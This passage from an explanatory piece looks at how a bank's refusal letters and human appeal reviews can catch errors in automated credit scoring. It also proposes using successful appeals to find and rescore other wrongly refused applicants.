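| Letter that reveals nothing: 0% spot the problem | 0 |

A clearer letter helps much more when the review is good. The last row is slightly unfair, because some people appeal without knowing what went wrong, and a thorough reviewer might find the error for them. A reassuring letter could also reduce the share of people who appeal, since explanations reduced people's intention to appeal in the Dublin court experiment.

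The review can also fail, because a second officer who sees the same "high risk" label and the same incomplete file will probably reach the same verdict. She needs the applicant's new evidence, the authority to overrule the score and, ideally, a chance to form her own view before she sees the score. She also needs discretion if the bank is to let applicants negotiate, as people in the workshops wanted, since the applicant who paid for a funeral has no error to report.

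Even in the best row of the table, 162 people remain wrongly refused, and many of them never read the letter. The bank can reach them by treating a successful appeal as evidence that its system may have made the same mistake with other customers. Once an applicant has shown that the system missed her second account, the bank can search its other refusals for missing accounts and score those people again without waiting for them to complain.
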